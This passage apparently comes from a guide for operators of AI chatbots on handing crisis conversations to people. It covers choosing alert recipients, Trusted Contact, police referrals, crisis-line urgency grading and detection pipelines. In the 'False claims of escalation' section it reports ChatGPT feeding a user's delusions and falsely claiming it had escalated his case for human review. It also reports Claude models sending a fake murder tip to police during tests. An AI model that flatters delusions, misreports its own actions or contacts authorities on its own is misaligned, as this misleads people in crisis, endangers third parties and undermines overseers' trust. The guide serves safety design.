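| Clinician | Can assess and treat; in some places can start detention in hospital | High | Clinic hours, unless someone is on call | History, diagnosis, medication | Unwanted hospital admission |
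| Volunteer moderator | Can remove posts and ban members | Usually none | Whenever one is online | A username and past posts | A ban, gossip in the community |
| Parent | Wide over a child, very little over an adult | Usually none | Often home at night | Deep, but perhaps not of this problem | Punishment, violence, eviction |
| Nominated contact | None | Usually none | Unpredictable | Usually good, since the user chose them | Gossip, or control by an abusive partner |
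| Police | Can enter a home in an emergency, detain and arrest | Varies; some have crisis training | Always | Usually none | Force, arrest, a criminal record |

Late on a Friday, the counsellor who knows the student is off duty, and the police will answer but don't know her. To choose between them, it helps to ask what the user needs in the next few hours. A student who may hurt herself tonight needs an adult with her in person, usually a parent. The clinic's patient, who has stopped his medication, needs someone who can judge whether he is becoming ill and change his treatment. His sister cannot do that, but she could drive him to the clinic.

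In the gaming community, a moderator can ban the member who has found another member's address. The ban would not protect the person he is threatening, and the community could lose track of him, as OpenAI did with the user it banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The moderator would do better to pass the messages to the platform's paid safety staff, who can see account details, warn the target and call the police. Alternatively, the assistant could send the messages straight to those staff, so the volunteer moderator doesn't have to handle them.

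Someone with the authority to act may not have the training to judge when to act. A mother, for example, can take her daughter to hospital at midnight but may not know when she should. An alert to an untrained recipient should include the first thing to do and the phone number of someone who can advise.

### When the natural recipient is the danger

At night, a parent is the best recipient for most children, but an alert about violence at home may reach the person the child fears.

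OECD's *AI Chatbot Interaction Leads to Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse in Paraná* (2026) summarises the case of a 12-year-old Brazilian girl who discussed her abuse with a chatbot. Her family found out as a result and protected her, and the police arrested a suspect. If the abuser had picked up her phone, the same chat history would have warned him.

Before an operator sends its first alert to parents, it should build in an exception for conversations that describe the recipient, or anyone in the recipient's household, as a source of harm. A reviewer should check for such conversations. When the reviewer finds one, the operator should block every route by which it could reach that household, including email summaries and linked parent accounts such as Khan Academy's, and send the case to someone outside the home. In a school this is the counsellor or child protection lead, who will usually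 have a legal duty to report it. If the child is in immediate danger, the reviewer should also call the police. The tutor should ask whether anyone else can see the screen before it mentions any of this. If no reviewer reads alerts before they go out, the software should alert the school instead of the parents whenever a conversation mentions violence or fear at home.

Some children will have written such things in anger, and holding back the alert will delay help from a good parent. But a counsellor who learns that the parent is safe can phone him ten minutes later, and nobody can recall an alert once an abusive parent has read it. The hardest case is a child who is about to attempt suicide with only the accused parent at home. The operator should call an ambulance or the police at once, because it has no time to find out whether the parent is safe.

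The same exception should apply to other recipients. A patient may tell the chatbot that his therapist has mistreated him, a member may be afraid of a moderator, and a nominated contact may turn out to be a controlling partner. Every policy therefore needs a second recipient who neither lives with nor works for the first.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

One way to avoid an unsuitable recipient is to let the user choose. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets adults do this. OpenAI announced the feature on 7 May 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* and gives further operating details in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*.

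1. The user opts in by naming one adult in the settings.
2. OpenAI sends that person an invitation that explains the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week. If they do not, the user can name somebody else.
3. When automated monitoring picks up talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly, and suggests ways to begin. No reviewer reads the conversation unless the user has received this warning.
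4. A small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers find that there may be a serious safety concern, the contact gets a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app. It gives the user's name, mentions that suicide came up in a worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or other details of the chat.

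The first two steps are the best part of the design. Both people have agreed to the arrangement, and OpenAI advises them to discuss beforehand what support would look like. The warning in step 3 gives the user a chance to reach out to the contact herself. However, users can remove their contact at any time, apparently even after seeing the warning and before the notice goes out. That is reasonable in a voluntary scheme, but an operator cannot rely on the feature when a user is determined to keep the contact from finding out.

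An hour is fast enough for a friend to check in, but it is far too slow if the user is about to act, and OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service. The brief notice also suits a close friend, who can phone the user and hear how she sounds, better than it would suit other recipients. A school counsellor with hundreds of students would need to read the passage to know how worried to be.

The main weakness is that each account can have only one contact, who may be asleep. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe any way for the contact to confirm seeing the notice, or any second person to try. The feature also does nothing for people who have nobody to name, and some of them are likely to be at high risk. It is not available in the workspaces that OpenAI sells to businesses and schools.

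### How other services choose

For teenagers, OpenAI notifies the parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. OpenAI says that parents cannot read the conversations and that trained reviewers check for signs of acute distress before a parent is notified. The parent then gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, by email, text message, push notification or all three. A parent has far more authority than a friend and is probably in the same house. But the teenager did not choose the parent for this purpose, so the exception for dangerous parents is essential here, though it is not for Trusted Contact.

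School monitoring services can try harder to reach someone. Gaggle, a company that scans students' school accounts for US districts, describes its procedure in its *Student Trust and Privacy Center*. One reviewer checks each item that the software flags, and a second judges how serious and urgent it is. If it is worrying but not urgent, Gaggle emails the district's named contacts. If there seems to be an immediate threat, the reviewer phones them. Gaggle asks the police to check on the child only if three attempts to reach the contacts fail and the child's life appears to be in imminent danger.

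Gaggle says that this last step happens in about 0.41% of the incidents it reports. Gaggle (2021) told three US senators that it had alerted districts to possible suicide or violence more than 235,000 times in the past year, and 0.41% of that would be nearly a thousand police visits. According to the letter, Gaggle normally holds a student's name, grade and school, but only rarely an address. A district that relies on the police as a fallback must therefore make sure that somebody can give them an address, even in the middle of the night.

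In a clinician-supervised product, the reviewer can also be the recipient. In the pilot run by Graupensperger and colleagues, for example, clinicians read flagged transcripts within two hours. The clinician sees the whole conversation, nobody else needs to learn of it, and the first call goes to the user rather than a third party. This is the best of the four arrangements if the clinic can pay for it, but two hours is too long in an emergency, and many clinics have nobody reading at night.

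Community moderation usually works through a queue. Discord's AutoMod, for example, can block a message that contains a listed word and post an alert in a channel that the moderators read. Any moderator can deal with the alert, so each may assume that another has. This works for spam, which can wait, but works badly for a threat to someone's life. Reddit has a separate route for suicide. Users can report a worrying post, and the site sends the poster a private message with crisis resources. This doesn't require a volunteer moderator to act, but it doesn't send anyone to help either.

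### Police as the last resort

Police can reach a stranger's home at any hour, and often only they can stop an armed attack. They can also arrest, injure or kill the person they visit. Several cases from 2026 show what can happen when an AI company contacts the police.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), which draws on The San Francisco Standard. The man told the Standard he had been joking. By 4 September police had neither arrested nor charged him. Boguslaw, a reporter for The American Prospect, reports that Anthropic declined to show the police the messages, citing its own policy.

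In the Florida case, a woman allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages and a human review team reported them, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later explained that she used AI like a "diary". She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*), and the court set her arraignment for 2 November.

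A third Anthropic referral followed in South Korea. According to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), a man had threatened to blow up the company's headquarters, and the FBI passed the information to the Korean police. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) dates the threat to 24 November and the police visit to his home to 2 December. Officers found no explosives. The man said Claude's answers had irritated him and he had sworn at it as a joke.

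In the Brazilian case, a 36-year-old farmer wrote to ChatGPT for nearly two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and then killing himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and police arrested him on 19 June. The head of the police cybercrime unit said the man had allegedly planned to kill the boy before 20 June. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) reports that police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. He denies that he meant to hurt his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. After 54 days in custody, he was released on 13 August because the investigation had been delayed. By mid-September prosecutors had brought no charges, but he had to wear an electronic monitor and stay away from the boy and the boy's mother.

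These outcomes do not show whether the referrals were warranted, because a man who was joking and a man who lost his nerve when officers arrived would probably give the same explanation. The cases are also a poor sample, since OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges. Some of the referrals clearly concern serious threats. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and whose plan included places she often went. After OpenAI reported him, he received eight years' probation.

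Slow referral was one problem in these cases. More than three and a half days passed between the San Francisco threat and the call, and eight days between the Korean threat and the visit. Detection, review or the route through the FBI may explain the delays, but either man could have carried out an attack in the meantime. An operator should have a direct contact for urgent cases. If a case can wait a few days, the operator should use that time to look for a less drastic step.

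When the operator contacts the police, it should send the relevant passage with both sides of the conversation, as far as the law allows, because an officer cannot tell a joke from a plan without the exchange around it. In San Francisco the police apparently got a description without the messages. In Brazil, according to Rijo, the defence complains that OpenAI handed over the man's prompts without ChatGPT's replies.

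The operator may also have a stake in the case. Two of the three Anthropic referrals concerned threats against Anthropic itself. A company may take a threat against its own chief executive more seriously than one against a stranger, so somebody outside its security team should check that it applies the same threshold to both.

Finally, a police visit can cause the death it was meant to prevent. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, who told ChatGPT that he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. His father called the police the same day after an altercation, hoping they would take Taylor for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. The Brazilian farmer had written of a similar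 wish. If a user has expressed such a wish, the reviewer must tell the dispatcher and request a mental-health crisis team where one is available.

When only the user is in danger, the AI should try every other recipient who could reach them in time before contacting the police. But if someone else is in imminent danger, it may have to contact the police first.

### When nobody answers

An operator has not completed a handover until somebody takes responsibility for the case. An email can sit unread, and a read receipt shows only that a message was opened, perhaps by a counsellor who assumed that a colleague was dealing with it. A workable procedure has five parts:

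1. **Acknowledgement.** The recipient says or presses something that means "I am taking this", and the operator records the name and time.
2. **A time limit.** The operator sets it beforehand for each level of urgency. For an emergency it should be a few minutes.
3. **A second recipient.** When the limit passes, the reviewer calls the next person and keeps trying the first. Whoever acknowledges first takes the case, and the system tells the others.
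4. **After-hours cover.** The operator arranges a rota or pays an outside service for nights, weekends and school holidays.
5. **A final step.** The policy states when the reviewer calls emergency services and where the reviewer will find the address.

Suppose three people are on the list, and each answers within five minutes on 60% of Friday nights. If their absences are unrelated, the chance that at least one answers is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Calling them in turn could take 15 minutes, while calling all three at once takes five at most but disturbs more people. Their absences are often related, though. All three may be at the same football game, for example, so at least one recipient should work somewhere else.

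Contact details can also be unavailable when they are needed. In its letter to the senators, Gaggle describes a Texas principal who received an alert about a suicidal student on a Friday evening, when the district's student records were offline. He, the assistant principal and the police chief rushed to the school to get the parents' number from a paper copy. They reached the girl's mother, who found her just as she was about to take an overdose. Gaggle chose this story to defend its product, so it doesn't show how often alerts save lives, but it is a good reason to keep an offline copy of the contact list.

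While people make these calls, the AI should stop the lesson but keep replying. It should offer a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and encourage the user to go to someone safe nearby. It should not lock the chat, because her replies may be the operator's only sign that she is still there. If she stops answering, the reviewer should call emergency services sooner.

Some schools and clubs cannot afford staff cover at night. They should tell users this, and their AI should direct people to a staffed crisis line rather than just send an alert that no one will read until Monday.

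### False claims of escalation

The AI must also tell the truth about what is happening. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, spent more than 300 hours in a conversation in which ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Nolan reports that when Brooks realised ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it falsely told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and later falsely claimed that the conversation had been "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

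Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, found the statements so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. It had not. An ordinary user is unlikely to see through such a claim, and may put off calling someone who could help while waiting for a reviewer who will never come. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, but their replies were largely generic and included advice on personalisation settings.

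Operators can prevent most false claims by having the AI request a handover through a software tool that returns a status: requested, delivered, acknowledged or failed. The operator writes a fixed sentence for each status, and the user sees that sentence instead of the model's own wording. "I have sent a message to the counsellor on duty, and she has not replied yet" is more useful than a false assurance. An AI without such a tool should tell the user that it cannot contact anyone. It should also avoid promising secrecy if people may read the conversation.

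Letting the AI call the police on its own would be a mistake. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had sent a false tip to the police during tests. A reviewer should check any handover before it reaches a recipient who can do serious harm.

### A Friday night, minute by minute

Suppose the student who told the tutor that nobody would notice if she were gone had written this at 11:40 p.m. instead of 7 p.m. Her district pays for an overnight reviewer who can see students' addresses, and it keeps two staff members on call. Its policy is to call 911 if, ten minutes after the reviewer's first call, no adult is with the student or on the way to her.

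| Time | Reviewer and school staff | Student and tutor |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | | The student writes her message. The tutor leaves the fractions and asks whether she is thinking of killing herself. |
| 11:41 | The detector flags the conversation, and the reviewer opens it. | She answers that she is, and that it will be tonight. The tutor gives her the 988 number, explains that a trained person is going to read the conversation and may contact someone, and asks who is at home. |
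| 11:43 | The reviewer reads back through the evening's messages. | She writes that her mother is asleep and that she does not want to wake her. The tutor sympathises but does not promise to keep the secret. |
| 11:45 | The reviewer judges the case urgent, sees no sign that the mother is a danger, and phones the counsellor on call. The call goes to voicemail. | The tutor tells her that the reviewer is trying to reach a counsellor and that nobody has answered yet. |
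| 11:48 | The three-minute limit passes. The reviewer texts the counsellor and phones the assistant principal. | The tutor keeps talking with her and suggests that she go and sit near her mother. |
| 11:50 | The assistant principal answers and takes the case. The reviewer reads her the main messages. | The tutor tells the student who has taken the case and that she will phone her mother. |
| 11:52 | The assistant principal tries the mother's mobile, which is on silent, and then the landline. | The student is still replying. |
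| 11:54 | The mother answers and goes to her daughter's room. | The tutor tells the student that her mother is coming. |
| 11:56 | The mother confirms that they are together. The assistant principal stays on the line, asks her to lock away anything dangerous, and goes over when to call 988 or go to hospital. | The tutor stays available. |
| Saturday, 9:00 | The counsellor phones the family and records what happened. | |

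An adult reaches her in 16 minutes. With a one-hour target like OpenAI's, the review alone could have lasted until 12:41. The district could save several more minutes by letting the reviewer phone parents directly, if it trusts an outside company to judge which parents are safe.

Small changes in the facts would have changed the response. If the student had written that she had already taken something, the reviewer would have called 911 at 11:41 and the school afterwards. If both staff members had missed their calls, the reviewer would have called 911 at 11:55 and given the address. If the student had written that she was afraid of her mother, the reviewer would have sent emergency services and warned them about the mother, and nobody would have phoned the house. The reviewer would have left the assistant principal to report the suspected abuse that night.

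## Grading urgency: what crisis lines have learned

In the Friday-night example, the reviewer takes two minutes to judge the student's case urgent. Crisis-line staff make the same kind of judgement all day, and their organisations have written rules for it, measured some of the results and argued for years about the hardest part. A line has to judge urgency when it chooses which waiting person gets the next free counsellor. The counsellor may have to judge it again during the conversation, when deciding whether to send help to someone who does not want it.

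### Ranking the queue

According to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, answering people in order of arrival can leave an urgent message waiting behind less urgent ones. The paper reports that the main US lifeline answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts in 2020.

Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose volunteers answer text messages, has ranked its queue by computer since it opened in 2013. Its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes the first version, a list of 50 words such as "die" and "cut" that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. Anyone who used one of these words in an opening message went to the top of the queue. The list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge". Staff replaced it with a model that learned which words and phrases in a texter's first few messages were associated with conversations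 that counsellors later rated as high risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the list and had a 13% lower miss rate.

The charity also reports an accuracy of 90.2%, but this is weak evidence that the model identifies texters at risk. If one texter in ten were at imminent risk, a model that flagged nobody would be right 90% of the time. The model also predicts counsellors' ratings rather than suicide attempts, so it will tend to repeat their oversights.

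Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that by about 2018 a newer model was identifying 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and 94% of high-risk texters could get an answer in under five minutes. The charity gives no waiting times from before it ranked the queue, so it is unclear how much of this speed comes from the model. Stanford HAI reports that waits fell from over ten hours to ten minutes with a similar model, CMD-1. New working arrangements probably contributed, since a flag saves time only if somebody is free to act on it.

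False alarms do little harm when a model only ranks a queue. Suppose 30 people are waiting and counsellors answer one a minute. In order of arrival, the last person waits half an hour. If the model flags four people, including the last, she waits at most four minutes, and nobody else waits more than four minutes longer than before. *FAIIR* (Obadinma, Lachana and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13% of text conversations at Kids Help Phone, a Canadian youth service, were classed as high risk. A queue can easily absorb that many flags, although a school could not phone parents about 13% of its tutor's conversations. A person the model misses waits longer, because everyone it flags moves ahead of her. A ranked queue should therefore also move people up the longer they wait.

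The operator's reviewers can use this kind of ranking to choose which flagged conversation to open first. The AI itself needs no queue because it answers all its users at once.

### Four things to judge

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a US network of more than 200 local centres, known until July 2022 as the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask every person who makes contact about suicide. A companion guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, sets out the two questions they must cover:

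- whether the person has thought about suicide today or in the last few days
- whether they have already done something today to hurt themselves

Counsellors may use their own words, but they should ask within about five minutes, or within five to seven messages in a chat. The second question matters most for timing, because someone who has already taken an overdose may need an ambulance before they talk further.

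If the answer to the first question is yes, the counsellor assesses desire, intent, capability and buffers. Desire includes the wish to die and feelings such as hopelessness or being trapped. Intent shows in a plan, preparations or a plain statement. Capability is having the means and being ready to use them, and alcohol or severe anxiety can increase that readiness. Buffers are whatever holds the person back, such as company, plans for the future or mixed feelings about dying.

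*Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) explains how desire, intent, capability and buffers combine. Desire, intent and capability together point to imminent risk, and buffers may not change that. If desire comes with only one of the other two, buffers can determine whether the risk is imminent. Desire alone is fairly common and does not signal imminent risk.

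The guide defines imminent risk as a counsellor's belief that, if nobody acts, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future", but it gives no number of hours. Crisis Text Line has used a 24-hour limit, and a recent study of its conversations describes a 48-hour one. An operator has to set one limit for all its reviewers, who would otherwise each choose their own.

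When a counsellor finds imminent risk or an attempt in progress, the policy calls for the least invasive step that will keep the caller safe. The caller might put the pills out of reach, ask a friend to stay the night or accept a visit from a mobile crisis team, usually made up of mental-health workers. As a last resort, the counsellor may request emergency services without the caller's agreement, but only if the caller remains unwilling or unable to act for their own safety, or if an attempt is already under way. In those cases, the counsellor must make the request.

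A supervisor must be available whenever the centre is open, and ideally approves the dispatch beforehand. The centre must check that responders reached the person. Afterwards, a supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and looks for a gentler option the counsellor could have tried. This review can identify unnecessary dispatches, but a centre needs another check to find callers who should have had help and did not get it.

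### How often callers cooperate

The Lifeline wrote its first imminent-risk policy because counsellors had been doing too little. In 2003 and 2004, researchers listened in on 33 calls from people whose suicide attempts were in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services to six of these callers, and another eight changed their minds. In the other 19 calls, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger.

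Gould and colleagues (2016) studied practice under the new policy. At eight centres, 132 counsellors filled in a form after each call from someone they judged to be at imminent risk, covering 491 calls over several months in 2012. The rows in the table overlap because a counsellor could take several steps on one call.

| Result | All 491 calls | 99 calls with an attempt in progress |
|---|---|---|
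| Caller agreed to at least one safety step | 76.4% | 57.6% |
| Emergency services sent with the caller's agreement | 19.1% | 30.3% |
| Emergency services sent without it | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| Risk fell enough that nobody needed to send them | 39.1% | 10.1% |

Most people in acute danger agreed to at least one step, usually one they could take themselves. A quarter agreed to involve another person. It was much harder to get people to cooperate once they had begun an attempt.

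Counsellors acted without the caller's agreement on 18% of calls where the caller engaged well with them, and on 54% where the caller did not. The callers in greatest danger were also the hardest to engage, so this does not prove that better rapport prevents unwanted rescues. Operators can learn more from the difference between volunteers, who acted without agreement on 43% of their calls, and paid staff, who did so on 24%. That gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between centres. A teacher or moderator with no crisis training may turn to the police even sooner, so the operator should give them a trained person to consult first.

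The study relied on the counsellors' accounts and their own idea of "imminent". It did not follow the callers to find out who later attempted suicide.

More recent figures cover far more calls in less detail. Drapeau (2024), in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, analysed reports from Lifeline centres for the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. The centres recorded 38,759 emergency dispatches in nearly two million calls, or 2.0%. Callers agreed to 16,779 of these and did not agree to 16,402. In the rest, responders could not find the person. At least 0.8% of all calls therefore led to an unwanted dispatch. The 2016 figure of 24.6% is much higher because it covers only calls involving imminent risk.

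Drapeau asks anyone who cites the data to mention their limits. Reporting was voluntary, centres classified calls differently, and some entries were missing or contradictory. Practice has also differed widely. In a 2007 sample of four centres, before the common policy, the share of calls that led to a dispatch ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Between April and September 2021, calls from third parties led to 1,316 dispatches without the agreement of the person in danger and 744 with it. When people called about themselves, the two numbers were almost equal. An operator's reviewer who phones 988 about a user would also be a third party. In such calls, the counsellor has often not spoken to the person in danger and so has had no chance to win their cooperation. The guide recommends a three-way call, so a reviewer should try to bring the user into the call before leaving the case with 988.

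Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers an average of 13 days after their calls. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. However, counsellors did not invite anyone who had needed emergency services to be interviewed, so the study cannot show what people think of being rescued against their will.

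AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 Americans aged 15 to 34 died by suicide after the launch of 988, compared with 39,901 projected from earlier trends. The fall was 18.2% in the states where answered calls rose most and 10.6% in those with low uptake. That difference makes it more plausible that the line helped, although other crisis services were expanding in the same years. The figures cannot separate the effect of unwanted rescue from the effect of talking to a counsellor.

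### How well anyone can predict suicide

Under the policy, counsellors must predict what someone will do, and people are bad at this. In 2017, Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from five decades and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. In 2016, Matthew Large and colleagues pooled 37 studies that followed psychiatric patients over time. About 95% of the patients classed as high risk did not die by suicide, and nearly half of the suicides were among patients classed as lower risk. Spittal and colleagues found that machine learning has not solved the problem.

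For this reason, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has advised clinicians since 2022 not to use risk scales or sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or decide who should be offered treatment. It wants clinicians to ask what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

Most of this research covers months or years, while crisis line counsellors have to judge the risk tonight. The shorter period helps when the person reports a fact, such as having swallowed pills, because the counsellor has nothing to predict, but it helps less when the person reports a feeling. Drapeau cites the psychiatrist Robert Simon, who argued that suicide risk varies from minute to minute and that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists". Drapeau also says nobody has tested whether assessing desire, intent and capability improves short-term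 prediction.

A newer study offers some support for asking about means. Low, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *Text Psychometrics*, trained a model to identify the Crisis Text Line conversations that ended in a request for emergency services. Language about lethal means was its most useful clue, well ahead of hopelessness or talk of planning suicide. But counsellors there ask about thoughts, plans, means and timing in that order, so a conversation that mentions means may be one in which the counsellor had reached the third question. The test also compared these cases only with texters who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, means or timeframe, which left out the harder cases in between.

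The four factors are therefore best used as a list of things to find out. An operator that turned them into a score and withheld help from everyone below a cutoff would be doing what the British guidance warns against.

### The dispute over unwanted rescue

If nobody can reliably tell who is about to die, some people who get an unwanted police visit did not need one. Trans Lifeline, a US peer-support line run by transgender people, refuses to arrange such visits. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists only three situations in which operators will call the authorities: the caller asks them to, someone else faces a credible threat, or child-abuse law requires it.

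Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that non-consensual rescue can worsen the problems that make callers suicidal. Officers may mistreat or shoot a person in crisis. Their arrival may reveal to a family that a teenager is transgender, and the teenager may then lose their home. An adult with little money can lose theirs because of a hospital bill. The prospect of rescue also keeps people from calling, or from being honest when they do. Trans Lifeline calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions.

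Part of its evidence is a 2015 survey of about 800 transgender people. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they would have felt unsafe doing so. About a quarter of all respondents said a crisis call had led to contact with police or emergency staff. That is nearly as many as had ever called a hotline, so some of those calls presumably came from other people or went to 911. The fear extends beyond transgender people. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% were concerned that 988 would send the police.

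988 Lifeline's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) acknowledges that contact with emergency services can be traumatic and dangerous and that police are of "questionable efficacy" in preventing suicide. The Lifeline requires its counsellors to learn about these dangers. Its critics doubt that much has changed. Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis-line director, told Mad in America that the Lifeline's 2022 policy revision had dropped the term "active rescue" but was not very different in practice.

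The Lifeline has three reasons for continuing to send rescuers to people who don't want them. Most suicidal people remain unsure about dying until the end, and someone who calls a suicide-prevention service has shown that part of them wants to live. Acute distress narrows a person's thinking, so they may not see alternatives they would accept on another day. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs can impair their judgement further.

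These reasons are strongest when an attempt is in progress. Crisis Text Line paraphrases one texter as saying they had just taken a whole bottle of ibuprofen and already regretted it. A person who loses consciousness can no longer change their mind, and an ambulance crew can treat an overdose without police present. When someone has suicidal thoughts but no intent or means, a police visit carries all the dangers Trans Lifeline describes, there is little harm to prevent, and the Lifeline's own policy would not allow the visit.

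The two organisations disagree mainly about callers who intend to die, have the means and refuse every offer of help. Neither cites a study comparing outcomes for such callers with and without a rescue. Until someone does one, an operator should send rescue against a user's wishes only if an attempt is in progress or the user has stated a plan to act within hours, and only after the reviewer has tried to win the user's cooperation.

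### What an AI can borrow

An AI can ask direct questions about suicide as well as a counsellor can. A trial that Madelyn Gould led in New York high schools, published in 2005, found that asking students about suicide did not increase their distress or suicidal thoughts, although people sometimes worry that asking will give someone the idea. An AI tutor should ask when something a student writes raises the possibility, rather than follow the Lifeline's rule of asking everyone. About a quarter of the Lifeline's callers were suicidal when Gould's team studied it, but only a tiny fraction of a tutor's users will be.

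Crisis lines' preference for cooperation should also apply to AI, as should their practice of keeping a supervisor reachable at any hour. *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, a study of helpline staff, describes how they stay calm and keep supporting a young person who declines further steps. An AI should do the same.

The biggest difference is that a 988 caller is already talking to a trained person. The caller still has that person's attention when the counsellor chooses the least invasive step, but an AI that does the same by giving out a phone number may leave the user with nobody. Human counsellors achieved the fall in risk on 39% of the calls in 2012, and an operator has no grounds for assuming that its chatbot would match it. An AI should therefore bring in a person well before a counsellor would send an ambulance.

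The caller also chose to call, which supports the Lifeline's argument that part of the person wants to be stopped, and means the caller could have known what the service does. A student who opened a fractions tutor didn't make that choice, so the operator has to explain beforehand what it will do in order to get some of the consent that a call implies.

Sending everyone to 988 also has limits. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier, and that about three in four call centres reported being short of staff in a 2025 survey. An operator that relies on a crisis line should find out how long its users wait for an answer.

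### Grading one message

The clinic's patient has stopped his medication and has hardly slept since Sunday. At ten in the evening he writes to the chatbot, "I just want all this to stop." He may mean the sleepless nights or his life. The chatbot tells him that people who say this are sometimes thinking about suicide, and asks the Lifeline's two questions in turn.

| Thoughts of suicide? | Any self-harm today? | Grade | Next step |
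|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No stated suicide risk, but possible relapse | A clinician phones in the morning about his sleep and medication |
| Yes | No | Desire; intent and capability unknown | The chatbot offers him a call with the clinician on duty tonight |
| Either | Yes | Possible attempt in progress | The clinician phones at once to find out what he did, and calls an ambulance if it could kill him or he does not answer |
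| No clear answer | No clear answer | Unknown | The clinician phones him now |

Crisis-line data support the urgency given in the last row. In 53 of the 491 calls that Gould's team studied in 2012, counsellors could learn very little about the caller's state of mind. An attempt was in progress in 36% of those calls, compared with 4% of the calls from the most engaged group, so a reviewer should never treat an unanswered question as a "no".

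Suppose he answers the first question by saying he has thought once or twice that his sister would be better off without him. He answers the second by saying that he has done nothing, but that the tablets he stopped taking are all still in a drawer. He now has desire and capability but has stated no intent, so the buffers matter. He mentions one, which is that his sister is staying with him until Thursday and he does not want to frighten her.

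The risk is serious but not yet imminent. The chatbot asks whether the clinician on duty may call him, and he agrees. She calls and asks him directly whether he intends to take the tablets. He says no, and lets her ask his sister to keep them. She moves his appointment from next week to the following morning.

If he had written that he meant to take the tablets that night, all three factors would have been present, and having his sister with him would not have lowered the grade. The clinician would have phoned without waiting for his permission. She would still have first tried to persuade him to hand over the tablets and go to hospital with his sister, and would have called an ambulance if he refused.

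## Detecting a warranted case in a conversation

The clinic's chatbot had to recognise "I just want all this to stop" as a possible warning before it could ask its patient about suicide. Detection is harder for the school's tutor, because only about one in a thousand of its conversations is a warranted case and most of the rest are about homework. Operators usually combine several detectors with a human reviewer, since each makes different mistakes.

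### The detection chain

A typical chain has four stages:

1. **A fast classifier scores every message.** This small model answers in a fraction of a second. It often works on an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for messages with similar meanings, so it can catch wording that no keyword list contains. Operators set it to flag generously.
2. **A slower model reads the whole conversation.** This is usually a large language model. It can take into account that "I'm dead" came right after a poor test score, and it discards most of the classifier's mistaken flags.
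3. **The AI asks the user a question.** The answer may settle what no amount of rereading could.
4. **A reviewer reads the conversation.** The reviewer can check outside facts, such as whether the address a gamer has posted really belongs to another member, and decides whether to make a handover.

Suppose again that 100 of the tutor's 100,000 weekly conversations are warranted cases. The classifier flags 98% of those and 5% of the others. The slower model keeps 95% of the warranted cases it receives and 4% of the others, and the reviewer keeps 95% and 5%. Leaving out the follow-up question, the numbers fall like this:

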